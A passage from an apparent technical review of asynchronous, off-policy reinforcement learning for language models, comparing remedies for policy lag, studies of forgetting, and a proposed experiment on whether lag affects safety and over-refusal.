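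The perfect agreement within each column is less impressive because collapse was timed coarsely. Song and colleagues recorded a collapse at the first transferred version whose reward had dropped, so with an interval of 32, policies that failed at update 5 and update 30 would both be recorded as collapsing at 32. The main sweep also used one seed per setting, although three seeds for the larger model at an interval of 32 gave identical collapse times.

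In Xu's experiments, training collapsed sooner at the higher lag, at update 150 with a lag of 16 and at update 220 with a lag of 8. That difference is too large to come from rounding. Xu and colleagues trained a different model from Song's and apparently kept the lag constant, whereas Song's lag returned to zero at every transfer.

The numerical limits don't carry over between set-ups either. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on another set of problems with an interval of 16, unstable runs lasted twice as long as the Llama runs at the same learning rate. Tian and colleagues used 1,024 updates per batch, for which the Llama boundary would require a learning rate below about $3 \times 10^{-9}$, one-sixteenth of the lowest rate Song tested. Yet Tian's run with ordinary clipping almost certainly used a much higher learning rate, and it learned without collapsing. Developers can use the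 laws to plan a coarse sweep, but they have to find the boundary for their own model and then test their chosen settings for the full planned run length.

### What the remedies change

AReaL, an asynchronous training system from 2025, controls the lag directly by limiting how far generation can run ahead of training and using the oldest waiting answers first. The other remedies discussed here either select the training data or change the update.

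M2PO (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) drops the tokens with the most extreme ratios until the spread of ratios in the batch falls below a limit.

VCPO, the method from Huang and colleagues, multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size, measured relative to its value in on-policy training. If the effective sample size falls to a quarter of that value, the learning rate halves. VCPO also changes the baseline, the number it subtracts from each reward before the update:

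$$b = \frac{\sum_i w_i^2\, \lVert g_i\rVert^2\, R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\, \lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

Here $R_i$ is an answer's reward, $w_i$ its importance ratio and $\lVert g_i\rVert$ the size of its gradient. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1 and a ratio of 3, another has a reward of 0 and a ratio of 1, and their gradients are the same size. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.5 gives them weights of $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ and $-0.5$, so the first answer dominates the update. The new baseline is $9/10 = 0.9$, which changes the weights to 0.3 and −0.9 and makes the update less variable. Calculating this baseline added 19% to the time per update.

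GAC, from Xu and colleagues, adjusts each update according to how similar the new gradient is to the previous one. When the similarity exceeds a first limit, GAC shrinks the part of the new gradient that points along the previous one. With a limit of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.4, for example, it would keep a quarter of that part and all of the rest. When the similarity exceeds a second, higher limit, GAC skips the update.

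PACE, the method in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, rejects finished answers when too many are waiting. If 150 answers are waiting and the target is 100, it aims to reject a third of them. It ranks them by the lag they built up while waiting, plus a share of the lag from generation. That share is small if the policy's probabilities for the early part of the answer have hardly changed, so PACE doesn't reject a long answer just because it took a long time to generate.

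A version of PACE that ranked answers by age alone earned a higher training reward than synchronous training late in the run but a lower average test score, probably in part because its remaining training problems were easier.

μ-GRPO, from Tian and colleagues, generates answers in a few very large batches. It uses the wide clipping band of 0 to 5 and drops any low-scoring answer that contains a token with an extremely small ratio. The main experiments alternated between generating and training, so they were off-policy without being asynchronous.

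The table gives average accuracy in percent. The fifth column shows ordinary training at the same lag, and the last shows a synchronous run or, for μ-GRPO, a run with four updates per batch. The tests differ between studies, so scores are comparable only among rows with the same model, lag and tests.

| Remedy | Model | Policy lag | Tests | Ordinary training | With remedy | Little or no lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
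| VCPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 10 | MATH-500 | Unstable | 71.6 | 72.0 |
| VCPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Up to 10 | Countdown | Unstable | 41.9 | 38.4 |
| GAC | Qwen3-8B | 16 | Seven in mathematics | 48.0 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| M2PO | Qwen3-8B | 16 | Seven in mathematics | 48.0 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| PACE | Qwen3-8B | About 8 | Six in mathematics | 36.3 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| M2PO | Qwen3-8B | About 8 | Six in mathematics | 36.3 | 38.8 | 41.1 |
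| μ-GRPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0 to 1,023 | Five in mathematics | 41.2 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| M2PO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 0 to 1,023 | Five in mathematics | 41.2 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

AReaL has no row because these comparisons don't include it as a separate method. For VCPO, ordinary training means truncated importance sampling.

M2PO's results are the most revealing because they all come from teams presenting rival methods. M2PO nearly matched low-lag training with 1,024 updates per batch, but fell four points short at a lag of 16 in Xu's study. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K runs, it collapsed at a maximum lag of 12, and lowering the lag to 10 didn't reliably help. They suspect that M2PO suits batches in which every answer is equally old, whereas their system mixed answers of different ages. They also made the GSM8K comparison a stress test by using GPUs that tend to widen the mismatch between generating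 and training software. A remedy that works at one lag can therefore fail at a much shorter one in another system.

### Whether a remedy removes the whole loss

There is good evidence that a remedy can recover most of the lost accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' tests on four models, ordinary GRPO lost 3.5 to 7.4 points at a lag of 16, while GAC finished within about half a point of synchronous training on every model. Huang and colleagues report that VCPO matched synchronous training even with a maximum lag of 128. In Tian and colleagues' study, μ-GRPO scored slightly higher than low-lag GRPO on four of the five models, and training took about a third less time on average.

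μ-GRPO's benefit also extended to code. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained on programming-contest problems, scored 38.6% on LiveCodeBench with μ-GRPO and 39.3% with ordinary low-lag GRPO. Training took 45.7 hours instead of 98.9. In a truly asynchronous run on mathematics, with a maximum lag of 1,024, μ-GRPO scored 47.7%, compared with 47.9% for asynchronous GRPO with a maximum lag of 4, and took 17.4 hours instead of 22.3.

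These results don't establish that a long lag is harmless. GAC averaged 53.7% against 53.8% for the synchronous 8-billion-parameter model, but these averages give each 30-problem AIME exam as much weight as the 500 problems of MATH-500. GAC was 2.7 points ahead on AIME 2024 and 1.5 behind on AMC 2023, another competition test, so the averages are close partly because such differences cancelled out. The synchronous 8-billion-parameter model also scored slightly below the synchronous 4-billion-parameter one (54.4%), which suggests that the larger model was not a very strong baseline.

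The clearest loss is μ-GRPO's on Qwen3-8B-Base. Its average was 2.1 points below low-lag GRPO's, and it scored 81.8% on MATH-500, compared with 86.3% for low-lag GRPO. Some developers would accept this loss because the run took 25.9 hours instead of 58.2.

With the total number of updates fixed at 4,096, μ-GRPO's average score on Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell as the lag grew, from 48.0% with 1,024 updates per batch to 46.1% with 2,048 and 45.7% with 4,096. Tian and colleagues chose 1,024 as their standard setting because it did best on these tests, then used the same scores in their main comparison, so that comparison favours their method on that model.

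The other teams also tested their methods in the settings that favored them most. PACE rejects answers only when there is a surplus, and its main experiment used 12 GPUs for generation and four for training. If generation were slower than training, PACE would reject few answers. Huang and colleagues tested VCPO at lags of up to 128 on tasks with short answers, but only at a lag of 2 on tool use.

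Most of these runs are also too short to distinguish slower learning from a lower final accuracy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two by fitting a curve to accuracy on held-out mathematics problems:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$C$ is the computing time used, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, and $A$ is the accuracy at which the curve levels off. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing time at which the policy has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

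A method that leads early in training can fall behind later. For example, two hypothetical methods might both start at 30% with $B = 1$. The first plateaus at 55% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second plateaus at 60% but takes 2,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. The first leads 42.5% to 40% after 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads 55% to about 53% after 10,000.

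Khatri and colleagues found that the asynchronous schedule hardly changed the accuracy at which an 8-billion-parameter model levelled off. PipelineRL reached a similar plateau to the simpler method of making up to eight updates per batch, but it used less computing time because its GPUs were idle less. Of the lag caps they tried with PipelineRL, 8 worked best.

The choice of loss for learning from off-policy answers did change the plateau. Khatri and colleagues compared DAPO, a variant of GRPO that still clips tokens, with CISPO, which keeps every token but truncates its importance ratio, and GSPO, which uses a single ratio for the whole answer. CISPO and GSPO both reached a much higher plateau than DAPO. This fits Tian and colleagues' finding that tight clipping made accuracy level off early.

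But the comparison used a lag cap of 8 for all three losses, so it can't show whether DAPO's lower plateau came from stale answers or would also appear in synchronous training. The initial comparisons also lasted only about 4,000 GPU-hours, so their plateaus are partly extrapolated.

Khatri and colleagues raised the plateau from 52% to 61% by calculating the model's final layer in a more precise number format in both the generating and the training software. That gain is as large as most of the differences between remedies. Studies that don't correct the numerical mismatch between the two programs may attribute some of its effects to lag.

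### Tool use

Asynchronous training should help most when a model uses tools, because waiting for tool output makes answer times vary even more. But longer answers tend to have more extreme importance ratios, so stale ones are harder to correct for.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve mathematics problems with up to five tool calls and 12,000 tokens per answer. Even in synchronous training, the effective sample size was 55% of the batch, compared with the 100% they set for runs with shorter answers. Truncated importance sampling collapsed at a maximum lag of 2, while VCPO stayed stable and matched the synchronous run's best AIME 2025 score in about 42 hours instead of 105.

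| Run | AIME 2025 | Updates | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | – | – |
| Synchronous | 26.7% | 300 | 420.2 |
| VCPO, maximum lag of 2 | 27.8% | 220 | 168.9 |

VCPO's 2.5-fold speed-up comes partly from faster updates, which took about 11.5 minutes each instead of 21 (1.8 times as fast), and partly from needing 220 updates instead of 300. The gain from fewer updates is less certain because it depends on when a noisy score on 30 problems peaked.

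*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* tested PACE on mathematics problems for which Qwen3-4B-Instruct could run Python code. These are averages over the same six tests as before:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Synchronous | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no filtering | 29.2% |
| M2PO | 39.1% |
| PACE, ranking by age alone | 45.8% |
| PACE | 47.9% |

Unfiltered asynchronous training scored 15.8 points below synchronous training in the experiment with tools, compared with 4.7 points below in the one without. Lag may well reduce performance more when a model uses tools, but the two experiments also used different models and numbers of GPUs.

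PACE's lead over synchronous training is weak evidence that it is better. The researchers tested the asynchronous models every 25 updates and the synchronous one every 100, then reported the best checkpoint from the first 300 updates. The asynchronous runs therefore had about 12 chances to get a high score, while the synchronous run had three. The synchronous run also made four updates per batch, so its own lag reached three updates.

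PACE's 18.7-point lead over unfiltered training does not measure the effect of filtering alone, because the PACE run used four GPUs for generation and two for training, while the unfiltered run used two for each. M2PO had the same GPUs as PACE, so the 8.8-point gap between those two is a fairer comparison.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *COPC* that importance ratios only partly correct for policy lag. In PPO, a token's score depends on the text that follows it, which an older policy wrote. If the old policy made a sensible search but then misread the results, training would count the search as a mistake, even if the current policy would read the results correctly. Reweighting the search by its own importance ratio doesn't fix this.

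The COPC method also uses clipped importance ratios when it estimates these scores. It beat the strongest asynchronous alternative reported by 2.0 points on mathematics with tools and by 2.8 points on search tasks. In the search experiment, most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training, but COPC did not. Its gains persisted at a lag of 64, and each update was 1.7 times as fast as in synchronous PPO.

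When Hu and colleagues varied the strengths of COPC's two corrections at lags of 8, 12 and 16, changing one could raise or lower accuracy depending on the strength of the other. They scored these sweeps on AIME 2025 and then used the same pair of settings for every task, so the search result is the better test of whether the method works beyond the problems used to study its settings.

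## Effects of off-policy training on safety and earlier skills

Off-policy training might change behaviour that the reward doesn't measure, such as refusing harmful requests, even when the rewarded score stays the same. The main experiments on policy lag don't show whether this happens, because they measure only mathematics, code, tool use or a win rate. No well-known experiment varies lag and reports safety, over-refusal or truthfulness, though a lesser-known one may exist. The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of offline and online training, studies of forgetting, and released models whose developers trained them asynchronously.

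### Offline and online preference training

In 2024, three teams compared training on a fixed set of preferences with training on answers that the policy wrote itself. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Hamish Ivison and colleagues found that PPO with a learned reward did modestly better on average than offline DPO across a broad suite of tests that included safety and truthfulness. The quality of the preference data mattered more than the algorithm. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Shusheng Xu and colleagues also found that PPO did better, on dialogue and programming. Yunhao Tang and colleagues found that online training beat offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

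DPO and PPO differ in both their loss and the source of their answers, so comparing them can't show which of the two factors caused a difference in results. Later work separated these factors, for instance with Online DPO. Offline data also becomes more outdated with every policy update, while an asynchronous system can limit how outdated its data gets.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) directly measured the safety of models trained with KTO and IPO, two alternatives to DPO's loss, on either offline preferences or online ones selected with a new learned reward. The online data made the models considerably safer. But the new reward also changed which answers counted as better, so the gain may come from better labels rather than fresher answers.

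### On-policy data and forgetting

Studies of forgetting train a model on one task and measure how its earlier skills change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They used either GRPO with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty, or supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, which for mathematics and chemistry came from stronger models. The earlier skills they measured included general knowledge, coding, instruction following and truthfulness.

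The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping earlier skills. With GRPO, earlier skills hardly changed as performance on the new task improved. They declined with fine-tuning, most sharply in the mathematics experiment, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses in earlier skills.

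Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the policy. They measured the KL divergence on prompts from the new task, with the starting model $\pi_0$ first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This is the reverse of the divergence in the usual RLHF penalty, which averages over the trained policy's answers. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with a small image classifier, and 71% for the language models. The size of the change in the classifier's weights explained only 34% to 58%.

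In this account, reinforcement learning offers no special protection against forgetting. The classifier forgot less when the researchers trained it to imitate correct labels chosen to minimize the divergence than when they trained it with reinforcement learning.

A small example shows why learning from its own answers limits how far a policy moves. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A a probability of 0.4, correct answer B 0.1 and wrong answer C 0.5. Discarding C and rescaling gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. This new policy is always correct, and its divergence from the old one, averaged over the new policy's answers, is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A policy that always wrote B would also be correct every time, but its divergence would be $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Fine-tuning on answers from a teacher that prefers B moves the policy towards that more distant solution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that,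 under idealised conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, on-policy training converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original.

Another experiment tested whether the protection against forgetting comes from training on the policy's own answers or from training on wrong answers. On the chemistry task, GRPO caused little forgetting, and so did a simpler method that trains only on the policy's own correct answers. Fine-tuning and SimPO, an offline method that also trains on wrong answers, both caused more. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than the use of wrong ones.

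Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, which tested four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, again using verifiable rewards. REINFORCE is a basic on-policy method that, unlike GRPO, does not compare answers with each other. Each cell shows the change on the trained task, then the average change on the other tests, in percentage points.

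| Model and trained task | Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2, −27.8 | +17.8, −7.7 | +18.4, −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1, −38.5 | +8.6, +0.1 | +14.6, +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +7.5, +0.8 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2, −5.6 | +5.7, −2.9 | +17.0, −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4, −14.6 | +6.4, +0.6 | +8.4, −0.2 |
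| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4, −29.2 | +11.9, +0.1 | +29.2, +0.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main protection against forgetting and that GRPO's scoring of answers isn't responsible. The MMLU and Countdown results fit this conclusion better than the IFEval results do. On IFEval with the Llama model, REINFORCE lost more than twice as much as GRPO for about the same gain. With the Qwen model, it lost more than GRPO and gained only a third as much. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except for the Llama models on IFEval, so on-policy data alone doesn't seem to be sufficient in that case.

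Both studies include tests that matter for safety or honesty, but neither reports them separately in its main results. Shenfeld and colleagues combine TruthfulQA with the other earlier skills. Chen and colleagues include WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, in an average over five tests. The 3.4-point loss in the first row could therefore come from a 17-point fall on one safety test and no change on the other four.

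Some of the apparent forgetting may also be a change in format. After fine-tuning on Countdown, the Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 41.6% to 0.0%, perhaps because it answered ordinary requests as if they were number puzzles. Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar failure while developing Olmo 3's base model. Training on data that included the special markers between chat turns made the model print those markers during tests, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0. It scored 46.02 when ordinary text replaced the markers. Reading a sample of the answers would show whether a model has lost a skill or is answering in a form the grader can't recognize.

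KL divergence also predicts forgetting less well in Chen's experiments. Its correlation with forgetting across all models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. Policies with similar divergences can lose different amounts. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 29.5 points at a divergence of 846.6 and 19.5 points at 896.1 when fine-tuned on different data.

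### Answers that are only a few updates old

Most of this evidence compares fresh answers with another model's answers, or with answers written before training began. Shenfeld and colleagues say they didn't study online training on off-policy data, the kind of training an asynchronous run does.

In the three-answer example, lag should not change the final policy, though a model that imitates its own older correct answers may take longer to reach it. If a later version gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.15 and C 0.25, discarding C still leaves A with 0.8 and B with 0.2, the same target as before.

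The closest experiment supports this. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models on their own correct answers, generating new ones at the start of each pass through the data. The models were at least as accurate as those trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and they forgot little or nothing. With about 13,000 IFEval prompts and batches of 128, one pass takes roughly 100 updates if each prompt supplies one answer. The last answers used in a pass would then be about 100 updates old, a much longer lag than most asynchronous systems allow.

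When the models instead trained for two passes on answers written by the starting model, they forgot much more. Chen and colleagues attribute this to off-policy data, but the second pass also reused the answers from the first. Using new answers from the starting model in each pass would separate the effect of off-policy data from that of repetition.

Imitating correct answers avoids repeatedly lowering the probability of old low-scoring answers, which seemed to be the most dangerous part of training in Tian and colleagues' collapsing runs. Imitating an old correct answer moves the policy towards something it recently did, whereas penalizing an old wrong answer can move it further from behavior it has already abandoned, in a direction that isn't tied to any good answer.

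The loss also determines whether lag makes the policy move more or less. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* explains that PPO's clipping can tie the policy to an outdated and worse version of itself when the answers are old. AReaL avoids this by using the version that wrote the answers to correct for their age, and a separate version as the centre of the clipping range. An asynchronous PPO run without this change might drift less than a synchronous one because it learns less.

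*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that the rewarded skill can remain stable under off-policy training. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates and transferred new weights to the generating software every 8 to 128 updates. Average accuracy stayed between 46.32% and 46.64% across these intervals, although the policy moved away from the version that had generated its answers. Their method doesn't use importance ratios, so other losses may behave differently. The result covers only accuracy on five benchmarks and distance from the version generating the answers, so it leaves open questions about safety and total distance from the starting model.

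### Released models trained asynchronously

Olmo 3 is the best-documented model that combines asynchronous training with published safety scores. Its rate of unsafe responses changed during reinforcement learning, but without a version trained synchronously for comparison, nobody can separate the effect of policy lag from those of the prompts, the mixed rewards, the algorithm and chance.

Chance alone can change scores substantially. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter base model twice on the same midtraining data with different seeds, then merged the results. On GSM Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, the merged model beat one run by five points and the other by two, so the two runs differed by about three points. These runs used next-token training, but reinforcement learning is unlikely to be less variable.

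Comparing several asynchronous models wouldn't solve the problem, because their systems differ in much more than lag. *Motif 3* (2026) reports discarding answers more than one update old and limiting each token's importance weight to between 0.2 and 5.0. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that records which model version generated each token and decides whether to admit an answer based partly on its share of fresh tokens.

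The Solar developers also warn that short answers finish first, so a system that trains on answers in order of arrival begins with too many short ones and may learn a false link between length and reward. Refusals are usually short, so if the prompts include harmful requests or harmless look-alikes, the first batches could contain too many refusals, and a filter that drops the stalest answers could remove more of the long, helpful ones. No one seems to have measured whether this makes a model refuse more, but it could happen even if training on old answers were harmless.

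### What the competing explanations predict

Lag might leave safety unchanged once runs have reached the same reward. The PPO runs on TL;DR followed roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence at every lag, which suggests that old answers mainly slowed learning. Cho and colleagues' theory also supports this, since their limit on the change in safety depends on the best policy for the reward, not on where the training answers came from. Neither argument is conclusive, because two policies with the same win rate and KL divergence can refuse different requests, and a policy in training may never reach the best one.

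Alternatively, lag might do harm by moving the policy further for the same reward, or in a worse direction. Matching the runs in different ways can distinguish these possibilities. The table applies if training on the reward gradually weakens safety, as it seems to do slightly in models that already refuse most harmful requests.

| If lag… | After the same number of updates | At the same reward | At the same KL divergence |
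|---|---|---|---|
| only slows learning | The stale run looks safer | No difference | No difference |
| makes the policy move further for the same reward | Either run could look safer | The stale run is less safe | Equal safety, but the stale run has a lower reward |
| moves the policy in a worse direction | Either run could look safer | The stale run is less safe | The stale run is less safe |

At a lag of one, slower learning is the most plausible of the three effects, though it may be too small to measure. A worse direction becomes more plausible at lags long enough to bring a run close to collapse, because stale low-scoring answers can then push the policy in almost any direction.

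### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would train the same model at lags of 0, 1, 8 and 32 updates and change nothing else. Xu and colleagues used lags of 0, 8, 16 and 32 for mathematics. Adding a lag of 1 would cover the asynchronous systems that allow the least lag.

The starting model should already refuse most harmful requests but still have an unsafe rate of perhaps 5% to 15%, so that the rate can rise or fall. One set of runs would use a verifiable mathematics reward and another a learned reward for helpful chat. Neither set should train on safety prompts, because the aim is to test how training changes behaviour that the reward does not measure. A team that can run only one set should choose the learned reward, since it has been studied less and could directly encourage harmful help.

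A queue can produce the lag. At each update, the current policy generates a new batch, and training uses the batch generated *k* updates earlier. The starting model fills the queue with *k* different batches before training begins, so that no answers are repeated while the lag builds up.

Song and colleagues found that longer lags can require lower learning rates, so the experiment needs to compare lags both at a shared rate and at each lag's own best rate. A shared rate low enough to keep training stable at a lag of 32 may change the policy so little over 32 updates that old answers barely differ from fresh ones, and the experiment could find no effect of lag for that reason. Both comparisons should therefore report how far the policy had moved from the version that wrote its answers.

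Every lag should use the same set of training seeds, so that researchers can compare runs in pairs. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) is a useful example. It trained Gemma-4-12B-it with offline DPO, used the same five seeds to compare two ways of labelling the data, and reported refusals of harmful and harmless prompts for every seed.

Five seeds may not be enough here. If the paired differences in unsafe rate have a standard deviation of two points, the 95% interval from five seeds is:

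$$\pm\, 2.78 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx \pm 2.5 \text{ points}$$

Even an observed difference of zero would then fail a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin. Ten seeds would narrow the interval to about ±1.4 points. Testing four lags and both rewards with ten seeds each would take 80 runs at the shared learning rate, which is realistic for a model with a few billion parameters but not for a large one. A small pilot would show how much the runs vary before anyone chooses the number of seeds.

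Researchers should save checkpoints throughout training and choose in advance the reward levels at which to compare runs, such as half and 90% of the synchronous run's average gain. For the chat runs, a separate gold model or human judges should measure that gain, to guard against reward over-optimisation. Researchers should also measure KL divergence from the starting model in both directions, on the training prompts and on harmful and harmless requests, because a policy can stay close to the starting model on mathematics but differ greatly from it on refusals.

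Suppose a synchronous policy and a policy trained at a lag of 32 reach the same reward. The synchronous policy has a KL divergence of 12 and an unsafe rate of 8%, while the lagged policy has a divergence of 18 and an unsafe rate of 11%. If an earlier checkpoint of the lagged run, with a divergence of 12, also has an unsafe rate of 8%, the lagged policy is less safe because it moved further from the starting model. If that checkpoint's unsafe rate is already 11%, training on stale answers has moved the policy in a worse direction.

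Each checkpoint needs four groups of tests, with the results reported separately:

| Behaviour | Tests | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT | Share of answers that give real assistance |
| Harmless look-alikes | XSTest's harmless prompts and OR-Bench | Share of requests refused |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, and questions with a wrong suggestion from the user | Accuracy, and the drop caused by the suggestion |
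| Earlier skills | DROP, HumanEval+ and IFEval | Change from the starting model |

The refusal detector in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* checks the first 400 characters of an answer for set patterns. This method is consistent and takes little compute, but it measures only refusal, so answers to harmful requests also need a judge that reads them in full to assess safety. Researchers should report collapsed runs separately, because a judge can rate meaningless text as safe.

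The experiment also needs a run expected to do damage. Fine-tuning the same starting model on another model's mathematics solutions would work, since both studies of forgetting found large losses from this kind of training. If the tests can't detect a loss in that run, finding no difference between lags would be weak evidence that lag has no effect.

A last set of runs would use a truly asynchronous system with an average lag close to 8. If the models trained in these runs refuse more harmless requests than those from the simulated runs at the same reward, the likely causes are the order in which answers arrive and which answers the system discards. Repeating the runs with answers sampled evenly by length would test this.
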